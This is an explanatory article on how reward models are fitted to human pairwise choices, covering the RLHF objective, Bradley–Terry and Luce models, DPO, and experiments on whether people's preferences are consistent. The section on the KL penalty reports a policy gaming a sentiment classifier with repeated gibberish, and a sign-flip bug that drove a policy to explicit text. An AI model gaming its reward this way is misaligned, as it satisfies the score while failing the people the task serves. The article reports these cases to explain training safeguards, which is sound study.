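# What human pairwise comparisons assume about preferences when training reward models

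## Two sources of reward for training a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), after which it can continue whatever text it receives. A second phase, post-training, changes how the model responds to people. Some post-training methods use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, each answer receives a number, and training makes answers with high numbers more likely.

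The reward can come from a network that developers fit to people's choices between answers, or from a classifier built for another purpose, such as sorting film reviews into favourable and unfavourable ones. The two sources rest on different assumptions about what people want.

### Basic terms

The prompt is the text the model receives, and the answer is the text it produces in response. The policy is the model being trained, viewed as a probability distribution over all possible answers to each prompt. The reference policy is the same model before reinforcement learning. The reward is a number assigned to each answer, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the average reward of its answers.

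*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) introduces the learning process with a thermostat. The thermostat begins by switching a heater on and off at random, earns a reward of 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and after many trials settles on a sensible rule. Training a language model is simpler in one respect, because the next prompt doesn't depend on the last answer. A program draws a prompt from a dataset, the language model writes one answer, and the whole answer gets one score as its reward, with no example answer to copy. The update then makes answers that scored well more likely and answers that scored badly less likely.

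Anyone can write down the reward for the thermostat, but nobody can do so for most uses of language. Lambert says in *Lecture 1* that people easily spot a helpful answer but struggle to express "helpful" as a formula. Both procedures below are ways around that difficulty.

### Continuing a story happily

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, ran both procedures on the same small task. They used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with some extra training on novels. The policy had to continue a book excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens with 24 tokens of positive, happy text. In one excerpt, three people walk up to the counter of a police station, where a constable is studying some papers. In one of the reference policy's continuations, a member of the group asked to speak to the police officer. After training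 on human choices, the policy wrote that the constable stood up and smiled, "obviously pleased to see them".

In the first procedure, the reference policy writes four continuations of each excerpt and a labeler picks the happiest. Labelers had written instructions to consider the moods of the characters and narrator and the mood implied by the events, and to treat sexually explicit or offensive content as strongly negative. A second network, the reward model, starts as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single score. It is fitted so that the chosen continuations tend to score higher than the rejected ones. With only two options, the fitting rule is the Bradley–Terry formula. The policy is then trained on the reward model's scores. About 5,000 human choices were enough for this task, but the policy produced two million continuations during training, so nearly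 all the scores used to train it were for continuations that no labeler had read.

The second procedure uses no labelers. Ziegler and colleagues trained a classifier on Amazon product reviews to predict whether a review was positive or negative, and applied it to the story continuations. Their reward was the classifier's log odds,

$$r(x,y)=\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where *p* is the probability that the classifier gives to "positive", *x* is the prompt and *y* the answer. Log odds of 0 correspond to an even chance and log odds of 8 to a probability of 99.97%.

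| | Reward learned from comparisons | Fixed classifier reward |
|---|---|---|
| Data behind the score | Choices among four story continuations | Product reviews, sorted into positive and negative |
| Who judges the policy's kind of text | Labelers, on a small sample | Nobody |
| What the network outputs | One number per continuation | One number per continuation |
| Reinforcement learning algorithm | Proximal policy optimisation | Proximal policy optimisation |
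| Restraint on the policy | KL penalty | KL penalty |

The lower rows match because the reinforcement learning half is the same. It needs a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, and either network can serve as that function. Lambert notes in passing that "any other classification model" can replace the learned model of preferences.

### The objective and its optimum

In both procedures, training looks for the policy π that maximises

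$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers to prompts from the dataset *D*. The second is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over answers that the policy writes. It is zero when the policy has not moved and grows as the policy favours answers that the reference policy would rarely give. For the happy-continuation task with human labels, Ziegler and colleagues aimed for a divergence of 10 nats (units of natural logarithm). At that divergence, a typical continuation from the trained policy is about 22,000 times more likely under that policy than under the reference policy. The coefficient β sets how heavily the objective penalises divergence.

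This problem has an exact solution. For a single prompt, collecting the terms under one logarithm turns the objective into

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*}\big),\qquad \pi^{*}(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Nothing the policy does can change Z(x), and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. The best policy is therefore π*, which is the reference policy with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled.

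Suppose the reference policy gives a neutral continuation a probability of 0.9 and a cheerful one 0.1, and their rewards are 0 and 2 respectively. The optimal policy writes the cheerful continuation 23% of the time when β is 2, 45% when β is 1, and 86% when β is 0.5. The rewards and their ranking are the same in all three cases. How far the policy moves from the reference depends on the gap between the rewards relative to β, so the rewards must have the right magnitudes as well as the right order.

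Adding the same constant to every score for a prompt does not change the optimal policy, because the constant cancels in the rescaling. An answer that the reference policy would never give stays at probability zero whatever its reward. With the classifier's score as the reward and β at 1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference probability of each continuation by the classifier's odds for "positive", then rescales. A continuation with log odds of 8 gains a factor of about 3,000 before rescaling.

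Actual training only approaches this optimum. Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the optimal reward for their classifier, at modest divergences, by sampling many continuations from the reference policy and reweighting them. After two million training continuations, their policy's reward was still well below this estimate, but longer training closed most of the gap.

### Why the penalty is there

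When Ziegler and colleagues removed the penalty and trained on the classifier reward alone, the policy wrote strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" after every prompt. The average score was about 8, which means the classifier rated the gibberish as almost certainly positive. When they replaced the penalty with a bonus for variety, the policy still produced gibberish.

They gave three reasons for the penalty. First, it keeps some variety in the answers. Second, it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward is valid, because a reward model fitted to ordinary continuations has not been trained on strange ones. Third, in the style tasks, it covers part of what people want that the reward leaves out. Labelers judged only how happy a continuation was, so the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic by holding the policy close to the reference policy.

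The penalty does not correct a wrong reward, as an accident in the same project showed. A bug reversed the sign of the reward while training still pulled the policy towards natural language. Labelers had been instructed to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the policy soon responded to every prompt with fluent, sexually explicit text.

### Three distinctions that people run together

"Human comparisons" and "a fixed classifier" are shorthand for bundles of choices, and developers can make each choice separately.

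Judgments can be absolute, with a person evaluating one item in isolation, or comparative, with the person setting it against others. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, call this distinction the arity of feedback. An absolute judgment has no reference point, so the person has to keep their own standard consistent. An early version of Ziegler and colleagues' project asked labelers for ratings from 1 to 10. Two good labelers would often use the scale differently, many scores bunched at values such as 7 and 8, and ratings drifted as the policy changed and labelers adjusted to its new output. Tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful as ratings, so the team switched. The reward model trained on these comparisons still assigns an absolute number to a single answer.

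A human or a program can give either absolute scores or comparisons. In TAMER, a system from 2008, people gave absolute scores to an agent's actions. Ziegler and colleagues also used a program to make comparisons, simulating a labeler that always chose the continuation with the higher classifier score. Commercial practice has also moved toward automated judgments, and Lambert remarks that much of the feedback behind today's reward models comes from AI systems.

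The third choice is whether the score changes while the policy trains. In the generic procedure that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, people judge fresh behaviour, the reward model updates, the policy trains a little more, and the cycle repeats. Many projects don't repeat the cycle. For the happy continuations, Ziegler and colleagues compared a reward model fitted only once with one refitted 19 times on new choices. Labelers preferred the results of each equally often. In summarising articles, refitting seemed to help, though the researchers said noise might account for much of the gap in their automatic scores.

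A frozen reward model and a sentiment classifier both stay fixed while the policy trains, but their scores are based on different evidence. The reward model was trained on labelers' judgments of the kind of text the policy would write, made for the task at hand. The classifier's training data was a different kind of text, labeled for a different purpose. Labelers preferred the policy trained on comparisons to the one trained on the classifier, but the two rewards differ in several ways, so this result alone doesn't show that the comparisons were the reason.

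### From Atari games to rubrics

The idea of learning a goal from people's choices predates its use on language models. Kaufmann and colleagues trace the modern form to two 2011 papers that independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues applied it with deep neural networks, training agents in Atari games on people's choices between clips of gameplay. Ziegler and colleagues brought the method to language models in 2019. OpenAI's InstructGPT followed in 2022 and set the standard recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert summarises in three steps: supervised training on about 10,000 example answers, a reward model fitted to comparisons on 33,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. OpenAI said it trained ChatGPT with the same methods, apart from small differences in data collection.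 Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, optimizes the same objective but trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Human comparisons are now one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists human feedback alongside two alternatives. Verifiable rewards come from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer matches a known solution. Rubric rewards break the quality of an answer into explicit criteria, which a language model judges one by one before a program combines the results into a single score. *RubricHub* (2026) explains that verifiable rewards need a task with a clear right answer, so researchers later turned to rubrics for open-ended tasks. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes reward models trained on preferences as widely applicable but opaque and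 dependent on preference data. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* points out that a rubric reward depends heavily on the quality of its judge.

The comparisons can now also come from AI models. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) treats AI-generated preference labels as a separate method, which developers adopted because human annotation does not scale.

Developers often combine these rewards in one model. According to Lambert, the last training stage of DeepSeek R1, a 2025 Chinese reasoning model, mixed verifiable rewards for reasoning problems with preference-based reward models for general requests. Tülu 3, an open recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, used about a million preference pairs and then only about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* notes that recent technical reports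 also point to rubrics, judging models and programmed checks in large-scale training. It is unclear how much weight each reward carries in the leading commercial models, because their developers have not published full training details.

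## How the Bradley–Terry model turns choices into scores

A labeler's choice between two answers shows only which one they preferred, but reinforcement learning needs a numerical score for each answer. Developers usually convert the choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for ranking players from the results of their matches. According to *Bayesian Bradley-Terry Framework for Ranking Multi-Indicator Entities* (2026), the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the formula in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at it independently in 1952.

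In the version for players, as *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) sets it out, each player has a strength *v*, and

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{v_A}{v_A+v_B}.$$

A player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 in three matches out of four. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, v = exp(r), gives an equivalent formula:

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B).$$

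The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability: 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 73% and 3 becomes 95%. In reward modelling, the players are answers to the same prompt, and *r* is the score the reward model must learn. The standard formula doesn't allow ties, so the labeler must pick one answer. Economists know this model as the binary logit model of choice, as Rawat (2026) points out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*.

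### From noisy judgments to the formula

People do not always make the same choice when they see the same pair twice. One way to model this is to assume that each answer has a fixed score, which the labeler perceives with some random error, perhaps from skimming a sentence or being in a bad mood. The labeler then picks the answer with the higher perceived score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) starts from the same idea, treating the quality of each answer as a random variable and a choice as a comparison of two draws, one for each answer.

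If ε is the error, the labeler picks A over B whenever r_A + ε_A is larger than r_B + ε_B. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of this choice if the errors are independent and each follows a standard Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve where the chance of a value below *t* is exp(−e^(−t)).

To see why, suppose the labeler perceives A's score as *u*. The chance that B's perceived score falls below *u* is exp(−e^(−(u−r_B))). Averaging this over all the values that *u* can take, and substituting z = e^(−u), gives

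$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-(u-r_A)}\,e^{-e^{-(u-r_A)}}\,e^{-e^{-(u-r_B)}}\,du=\int_0^{\infty}e^{r_A}\,e^{-z\,(e^{r_A}+e^{r_B})}\,dz=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}},$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula again. The derivation needs the errors to have the same spread for every answer. If labelers judged long answers more erratically than short ones, the score gap alone would no longer fix the probability.

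The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927, with normally distributed errors. In its simplest form, each error has the same standard deviation *s*, and the probability becomes

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{s\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The two models are hard to tell apart when the answers are close in quality. If *s* is set so that a gap of 1 means 73% in both, a gap of 2 means 88.1% under Bradley–Terry and 89.1% under Thurstone. Telling those two figures apart would take roughly 4,000 comparisons of the same pair.

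The logistic and normal formulas give different score gaps for lopsided pairs. When labelers pick A over B 99.3% of the time, the logistic formula gives a gap of 5 and the normal formula gives a gap of 4. The difference affects training because the optimal policy depends on the size of the gap. With β at 1, a gap of 5 raises the odds of writing A rather than B by a factor of about 150, and a gap of 4 raises them by a factor of about 55. The labelers' choices are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assumed distribution of their errors.

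### Luce's axiom and choices among four answers

R. Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist, reached the same formula in 1959 without mentioning errors. His choice axiom states that the probability of choosing an option from a large set equals the probability that the choice falls within a smaller subset containing it, multiplied by the probability of choosing the option from that subset alone. The odds between two options therefore do not depend on which other options are available.

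Scores follow in one step. Let v(a) be the probability of choosing option *a* from the full set of options. Provided that every option has some chance of being picked, the axiom gives the probability of choosing *a* from any subset *S* as

$$P(a\mid S)=\frac{v(a)}{\sum_{b\in S}v(b)}.$$

With two options and v proportional to exp(r), this is Bradley–Terry. With four, it covers the happy-continuation task:

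$$P(y_1\text{ is the pick})=\frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}+e^{r_4}}.$$

Gumbel errors lead to this formula too, because each extra rival adds one more exponential to the integral. If one continuation has a score of 1 and the others have 0, labelers should pick it 48% of the time from all four, and 73% of the time when it is paired with any one of the others. The Plackett–Luce model extends this to full rankings by having the labeler pick the best answer, then the best of the rest, and so on. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe it as the generalisation of Bradley–Terry to several responses.

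The axiom can fail when options resemble each other. Suppose a labeler is evenly split between a story that ends with a smile and one that ends with a sunny street, and someone adds a copy of the smile story with one word changed. Under the axiom, each of the three stories gets a third of the choices, so the smile stories' combined share rises from a half to two thirds. But a labeler who first decides between the two scenes would still pick the sunny street half the time. According to the website Decision Science News, Luce offered the axiom as a simple theory with testable consequences rather than as the correct account of choice, and later researchers added the effects of similarity and context that he had left out.

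### The training loss

Fitting a reward model means adjusting its weights until the recorded choices become as probable as possible under the formula. For each record, the model's two scores imply a probability that the labeler would choose the answer they did choose. Taking the negative logarithm of that probability and averaging over the dataset gives the loss, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it:

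$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^{+},\,y^{-})}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y^{+})-r_\phi(x,y^{-})\big)\big].$$

Here y⁺ is the chosen answer, y⁻ is the rejected one, and φ denotes the network's weights. Training raises the score of y⁺ relative to that of y⁻ in proportion to one minus the predicted probability that y⁺ is preferred, so pairs the model already gets right by a wide margin have little effect.

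| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted probability of the recorded choice | Loss | Force on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, describes this procedure as "logistic regression on reward differences". Ordinary logistic regression predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. If a story's score were a weighted sum of two features, the number of cheerful words and the number of spelling mistakes, the inputs would be the differences between the two stories, such as three more cheerful words and one more mistake. A reward model applies the same regression to features that a neural network has learned. The regression has no constant term, because swapping the two answers must turn a probability of 73%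 into 27%.

A single comparison cannot determine the size of the gap between two scores. If labelers compared A and B once and A won, a larger gap always lowers the loss, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that scores for a fixed list of items can be estimated only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other, a condition called strong connectivity. A typical dataset for language models does not meet this condition, because most of its items are unique pairs of prompt and answer. Instead, one network is fitted to the whole dataset, so each choice also affects the scores of similar answers. The size of the gaps therefore depends on the network and on when training stops, as well as on the labelers.

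### Why 73% and 73% imply 88%

Suppose labelers compare three answers to the same prompt many times. They choose A over B in 73% of comparisons, and B over C in 73%. A share of 73% corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.7 is about 1, so the score gap in each pair is about 1. The gap between A and C is then about 2. Since σ(2) is about 0.88, labelers must choose A over C in about 88% of comparisons under the model. Multiplying the odds gives the same result, since 2.7 times 2.7 is about 7.4, and odds of 7.4 to 1 correspond to a share of about 88%.

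The model gives this figure without a direct comparison of A and C, so people don't have to compare every pair. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but only nine of the score gaps are independent, and the rest follow by addition.

If the share of labelers choosing A over C differs from 88% by more than sampling error, it contradicts the model. Suppose labelers chose A over C only 60% of the time. No set of scores fits all three results, but the fitting procedure still returns one. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the best fit places A about 0.46 above B and B about 0.46 above C. It predicts 61% for A over B, 61% for B over C and 72% for A over C. Each prediction is off by about 12 percentage points, yet the scores look just like those from a perfect fit. A researcher would discover the error only by comparing predicted shares with observed ones, which requires many judgments of the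 same few answers, and datasets built to train reward models rarely contain these.

### What comparisons cannot determine

*Scores have no fixed zero point.* Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the differences between scores unchanged, and so the choice probabilities too. The constant can be different for each prompt, so Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt.

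A score of 5 on one prompt is therefore no evidence of a better answer than a score of 2 on another. A high score also doesn't mean that the answer is good. If both answers to a medical question are dangerous, the less dangerous one still wins the comparison and gets the higher score. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* argues that, in practice, these scores provide no reliable threshold for separating acceptable answers from poor ones.

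*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the theory, explains that placing items on one scale requires comparisons that connect them, directly or through other items. Labelers compare answers to the same prompt, so the answers to each prompt form a separate group whose scores have their own arbitrary zero. *ResponseRank* gives the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code. Such data give no basis for comparing a poem's score with a program's, even though a reward model scores both with the same weights and its outputs look as though they share a scale.

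Developers sometimes set the zero point of the scores by convention. Rafailov and colleagues note that earlier projects shifted the scores to average zero for every prompt. Under this convention, the average answer to an easy question is rated as good as the average answer to a hard one. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but it affects comparisons between answers to different prompts.

*Scores have no natural unit.* With an explicit noise level, or temperature τ, the formula is σ((r_A − r_B)/τ). Doubling both the scores and τ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) proves this for scores built as weighted sums and fixes the unit by requiring the weights to add up to one. The standard loss sets τ to 1, so scores are measured in units of the labelers' inconsistency. Suppose two groups of labelers care equally about the difference between two answers,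 but one group's errors are twice as large. The noisier group's choices produce a score gap half the size. With the same β, a policy trained on those choices moves less towards the answer both groups prefer.

*Preference, inattention and habit can look the same.* *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers labelers whose log odds of choosing one answer over another are

$$\log\frac{q_{ij}}{1-q_{ij}}=a_{ij}\,(v_i-v_j)+\eta_{ij},$$

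where *q* is the choice probability, *v* is the reward, *a* measures how much attention the labeler pays to the difference, and η is a default lean towards one answer that has nothing to do with reward. A 73% share means log odds of 1. It could come from a reward gap of 1 with full attention, a gap of 4 with a quarter of the attention, or no gap at all and a lean of 1. It could even come from a gap of −1 and a lean of 2, in which case the labelers usually choose the worse answer. The paper proves that, for any list of rewards, some set of leans reproduces the observed frequencies exactly. More comparisons of the same kind cannot rule out any of these explanations, and neither can a larger reward model. Bradley–Terry arrives at a single answer by setting attention to 1 and every lean to 0.

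### DPO: the same formula without a reward model

DPO replaces the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula with an expression involving only the policy. Rafailov and colleagues take the formula for the optimal policy π*, with its rescaling constant Z(x), and solve it for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Calculating Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer to the prompt, which is far too expensive. But it is the same for all answers to that prompt, and Bradley–Terry uses only differences, so it cancels. Putting the difference into the loss and writing the trainable policy π_θ in place of π* leaves

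$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{+}\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^{-}\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^{-}\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This is the reward model's loss with a different expression for the score. An answer's score, called its implicit reward, is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy. Training needs only the recorded comparisons and these probabilities, so the policy does not have to generate new answers during training. Rafailov and colleagues tested the method on summarising, dialogue and film-review sentiment.

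The missing zero has visible effects here. Rawat works through a small decision problem, in which somebody keeps or replaces an engine at low or high mileage, with β at 0.5. He starts from known rewards, calculates the optimal policy, and then recovers the implicit rewards from it:

| Mileage | Action | Original reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
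| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The gap between the two actions is unchanged within each mileage level, at 1.5 for low mileage and 0.7 for high mileage. But keeping a low-mileage engine originally had a much higher reward than keeping a high-mileage one, and now its implicit reward is lower. Mileage plays the role of the prompt, so DPO's implicit rewards can also reverse the order of answers to different prompts.

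In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dispute that the two methods always optimise the same objective. They point out that the optimal policy's log odds of writing the chosen answer rather than the rejected one equal the reference policy's log odds plus the reward gap divided by β. Suppose the reference policy favours the rejected answer by 20 to 1, a log odds of about −3, and the reward gap is 1 with β at 0.5. Training adds 2, which raises the log odds to about −1, so the optimal policy still writes the rejected answer about 2.7 times as often as the chosen one. Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO and RLHF are not equivalent in such cases.

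Z(x) cancels whichever answer the policy favours, so the derivation does not support quite so strong a conclusion. If choices follow Bradley–Terry exactly and the policy is flexible enough, the DPO loss is lowest at log odds of −1, the same value RLHF would reach. The example does show that either method can produce a policy that favours the answer people reject, if the reference policy favours that answer heavily enough and the penalty is strong. DPO's loss can still fall steadily during training, because it measures improvement over the reference policy.

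### The five premises

Training a policy on scores learned from comparisons relies on five premises about the people making them:

1. Single scale: a person's choices fit one ranking from worse to better. A stable cycle would falsify this, with the same person regularly choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A.
2. Strength from frequency: how often a person chooses A over B depends only on the gap between their scores. Shares of 73%, 73% and reliably something other than 88% would falsify this.
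3. Common scale: all labelers share the same scores. Two groups of labelers who consistently choose opposite answers to the same prompt would falsify this.
4. Choice tracks quality: the chosen answer is the better one for the purpose. Labelers who regularly chose an answer that a careful check showed to be worse would falsify this.
5. Validity beyond the compared answers: the fitted score holds for answers unlike those that labelers compared. Answers whose scores rise while fresh human judgments of them fall would falsify this.

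The formula expresses premises 1 and 2. Premise 2 is stricter, because a person can rank options consistently and still choose between them with frequencies that no differences in score can reproduce. Raheja and Pochhi similarly divide the model's assumptions into dependence on reward differences and transitivity, and say that human choices violate both in practice.

Developers rely on premise 3 when they pool data from different labelers. The formula has no term for who is choosing, but a developer could fit a separate scale to each labeler without changing it. Rawat argues that a score fitted to pooled data reflects a particular way of combining people's preferences, which depends on whom the developer sampled and on the loss function, rather than a neutral "human preference."

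Premises 4 and 5 come from how developers use the score. A psychologist who only wanted to predict which of two answers people will pick could use Bradley–Terry without either premise, as long as the new pairs resembled the old ones. A developer needs premise 4 because training treats the score as a measure of what the answers are worth, and premise 5 because the policy writes answers that no labeler has seen. Even a perfect fit to every recorded choice would not test either premise.

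DPO inherits premises 1 to 4 unchanged, since it fits the same formula to the same choices. Whether it also inherits premise 5 is less clear. Raheja and Pochhi credit DPO with removing one of RLHF's two approximations, the reliance on a reward model to generalise to new answers. Yet the policy itself then has to generalise, because it assigns probabilities to every possible answer and DPO trains it only on the compared ones. The same survey reports a theorem that DPO needs data covering the whole range of answers a policy might give, while reinforcement learning on fresh answers needs data covering only those the optimal policy would give. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Lin and colleagues that DPO's implicit reward generalises significantly worse than an explicit reward model when the data shift.

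## Whether one person's choices fit a single scale

Premise 1 can fail even with a single labeler, because one person's choices fit a ranking from worse to better only if they meet certain conditions.

*Completeness* means that for any two answers, the person either prefers one or finds them equally good. Someone torn between a blunt, accurate answer and a warm, vague one may be indifferent, or may have no settled way of weighing accuracy against warmth. A small improvement to one answer, such as correcting a typo, helps to tell these cases apart. An indifferent person should then prefer the improved answer, but someone who can't weigh the two qualities will probably stay undecided.

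*Transitivity* means that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

*Independence from the other options shown* means that adding C to the screen doesn't change which of A and B the person prefers.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), concerns choices between gambles. It assumes completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if someone ranks A over B over C, they find some gamble between A and C exactly as good as B. Independence requires that mixing the same third outcome into two gambles, in the same proportion, does not change which one the person prefers. A person who meets all four conditions chooses as if maximising the average of a numerical utility.

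A Bradley–Terry score requires transitivity and choice frequencies that fit together, as in the example of 73%, 73% and 88%, but not the conditions on gambles. Completeness holds because the labeling screen requires a choice. When labelers choose among three or more answers, Luce's axiom also requires that the odds of choosing one answer over another don't depend on the remaining options. Training maximizes average reward, which treats an even chance of scoring 0 or 2 as equal to a certain 1. Labelers never choose between gambles, so their comparisons don't test this assumption.

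### Tversky's gambles

In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky looked for cycles in people's choices among five gambles. Each gamble was drawn as a disc with a shaded sector for the chance of winning. The chance rose in equal steps from 7/24 to 11/24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Neighbouring discs looked almost the same, so Tversky expected people to ignore the chance and take the larger prize. The difference in chance between the first and last gambles is easy to see, and the last also pays more on average ($1.83 against $1.46). Someone who chooses by prize between neighbours and by chance between the first and last prefers each gamble to the next, but prefers the last to the first.

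Tversky screened 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Each chose 20 times between every pair of gambles, and he reported that most violated transitivity in the way he had predicted. Because of the screening, the experiment can't show how common such cycles are.

In *Statistical Issues in Measurement*, Iverson and Falmagne (1985) found that Tversky's significance test was wrong for this kind of hypothesis. A suitable test showed significant violations of transitivity in only one of the eight students.

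Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that a person's majority choices can reliably form a cycle without their preferences being cyclic. Suppose someone ranks A over B over C on a third of days, B over C over A on another third, and C over A over B on the rest. They would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A two thirds of the time each, although their ranking is consistent each day. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of those three choices, so the three shares add up to at most 2 for any mixture of rankings. In the paper's experiment, with 18 participants and 20 repetitions of each pair, nearly everyone's choices fit a mixture of consistent rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives the same explanation for cycles in a language model's choices.

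This criticism supports the view that people are rational more than it supports premise 1. A labeler who switches between rankings is consistent at each moment, but no single set of scores describes all of their choices.

### A third option

In *Choice in Context*, Simonson and Tversky (1992) offered 106 people a choice between $6 and an elegant pen, and 36% took the pen. Another 115 people could also choose a second, clearly less attractive pen. Only 2% chose it, but the share choosing the elegant pen rose to 46%. Under independence, adding an option can lower the share choosing the elegant pen but can't raise it.

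The two menus went to different people, and a ten-point difference between groups of this size has a standard error of about 6.6 points, so the result alone is weak evidence. Other experiments have found the same effect, but *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) found that it rarely appeared unless the options were described with numbers, so it may be small for written answers. It also can't arise within a single comparison of two answers, because the labeler sees no third one.

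### Preferences formed while answering

Premise 1 is easiest to defend if the labeler already has a ranking and merely reports it. Many psychologists think people often form a preference while answering the question. In an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

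*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested something similar with answers from a language model. Fifty people compared pairs of answers and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One participant chose an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus, then praised the accuracy of the substituted answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet.

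The experiment shows that people often fail to notice when someone misreports their choice. It doesn't show that they would choose differently if they saw both answers again, because the explanation page showed only one. Some of the explanations also fit the original choice better than the substituted one. Wu cites an earlier finding that swapped choices between faces carried over into people's later choices, which is a more direct sign that preferences form during the task.

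### Repeated judgments of language-model answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured how often people repeat a choice. Participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

| First judgment | Same answer preferred again | Rate |
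|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Based on the number of comparisons alone (75), the plausible range for the overall rate is about 57% to 77%, but the actual range is wider because only ten people took part. The researchers considered the "slightly better" judgments too inconsistent to use when testing their reward model.

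A 68% repeat rate is compatible with a single scale. Leaving ties aside, a labeler who picks the better answer with probability 0.8 each time makes the same choice twice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Bradley–Terry allows for this kind of randomness. However, because the rate is low, a single judgment of a close pair is weak evidence of the person's usual choice.

### Presentation order and ties

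The available human evidence on presentation order is indirect. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 20 graduate students judge pairs of answers, with a different student judging each order of a pair. The verdicts conflicted for 14.5% of pairs when the answers came from models of different ability, and for 33.2% when they all came from one model. These figures combine the effect of order with disagreement between people. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), participants judged pairs a second time in reversed order after a long delay and gave very stable answers, but they were rating similarity, not preference.

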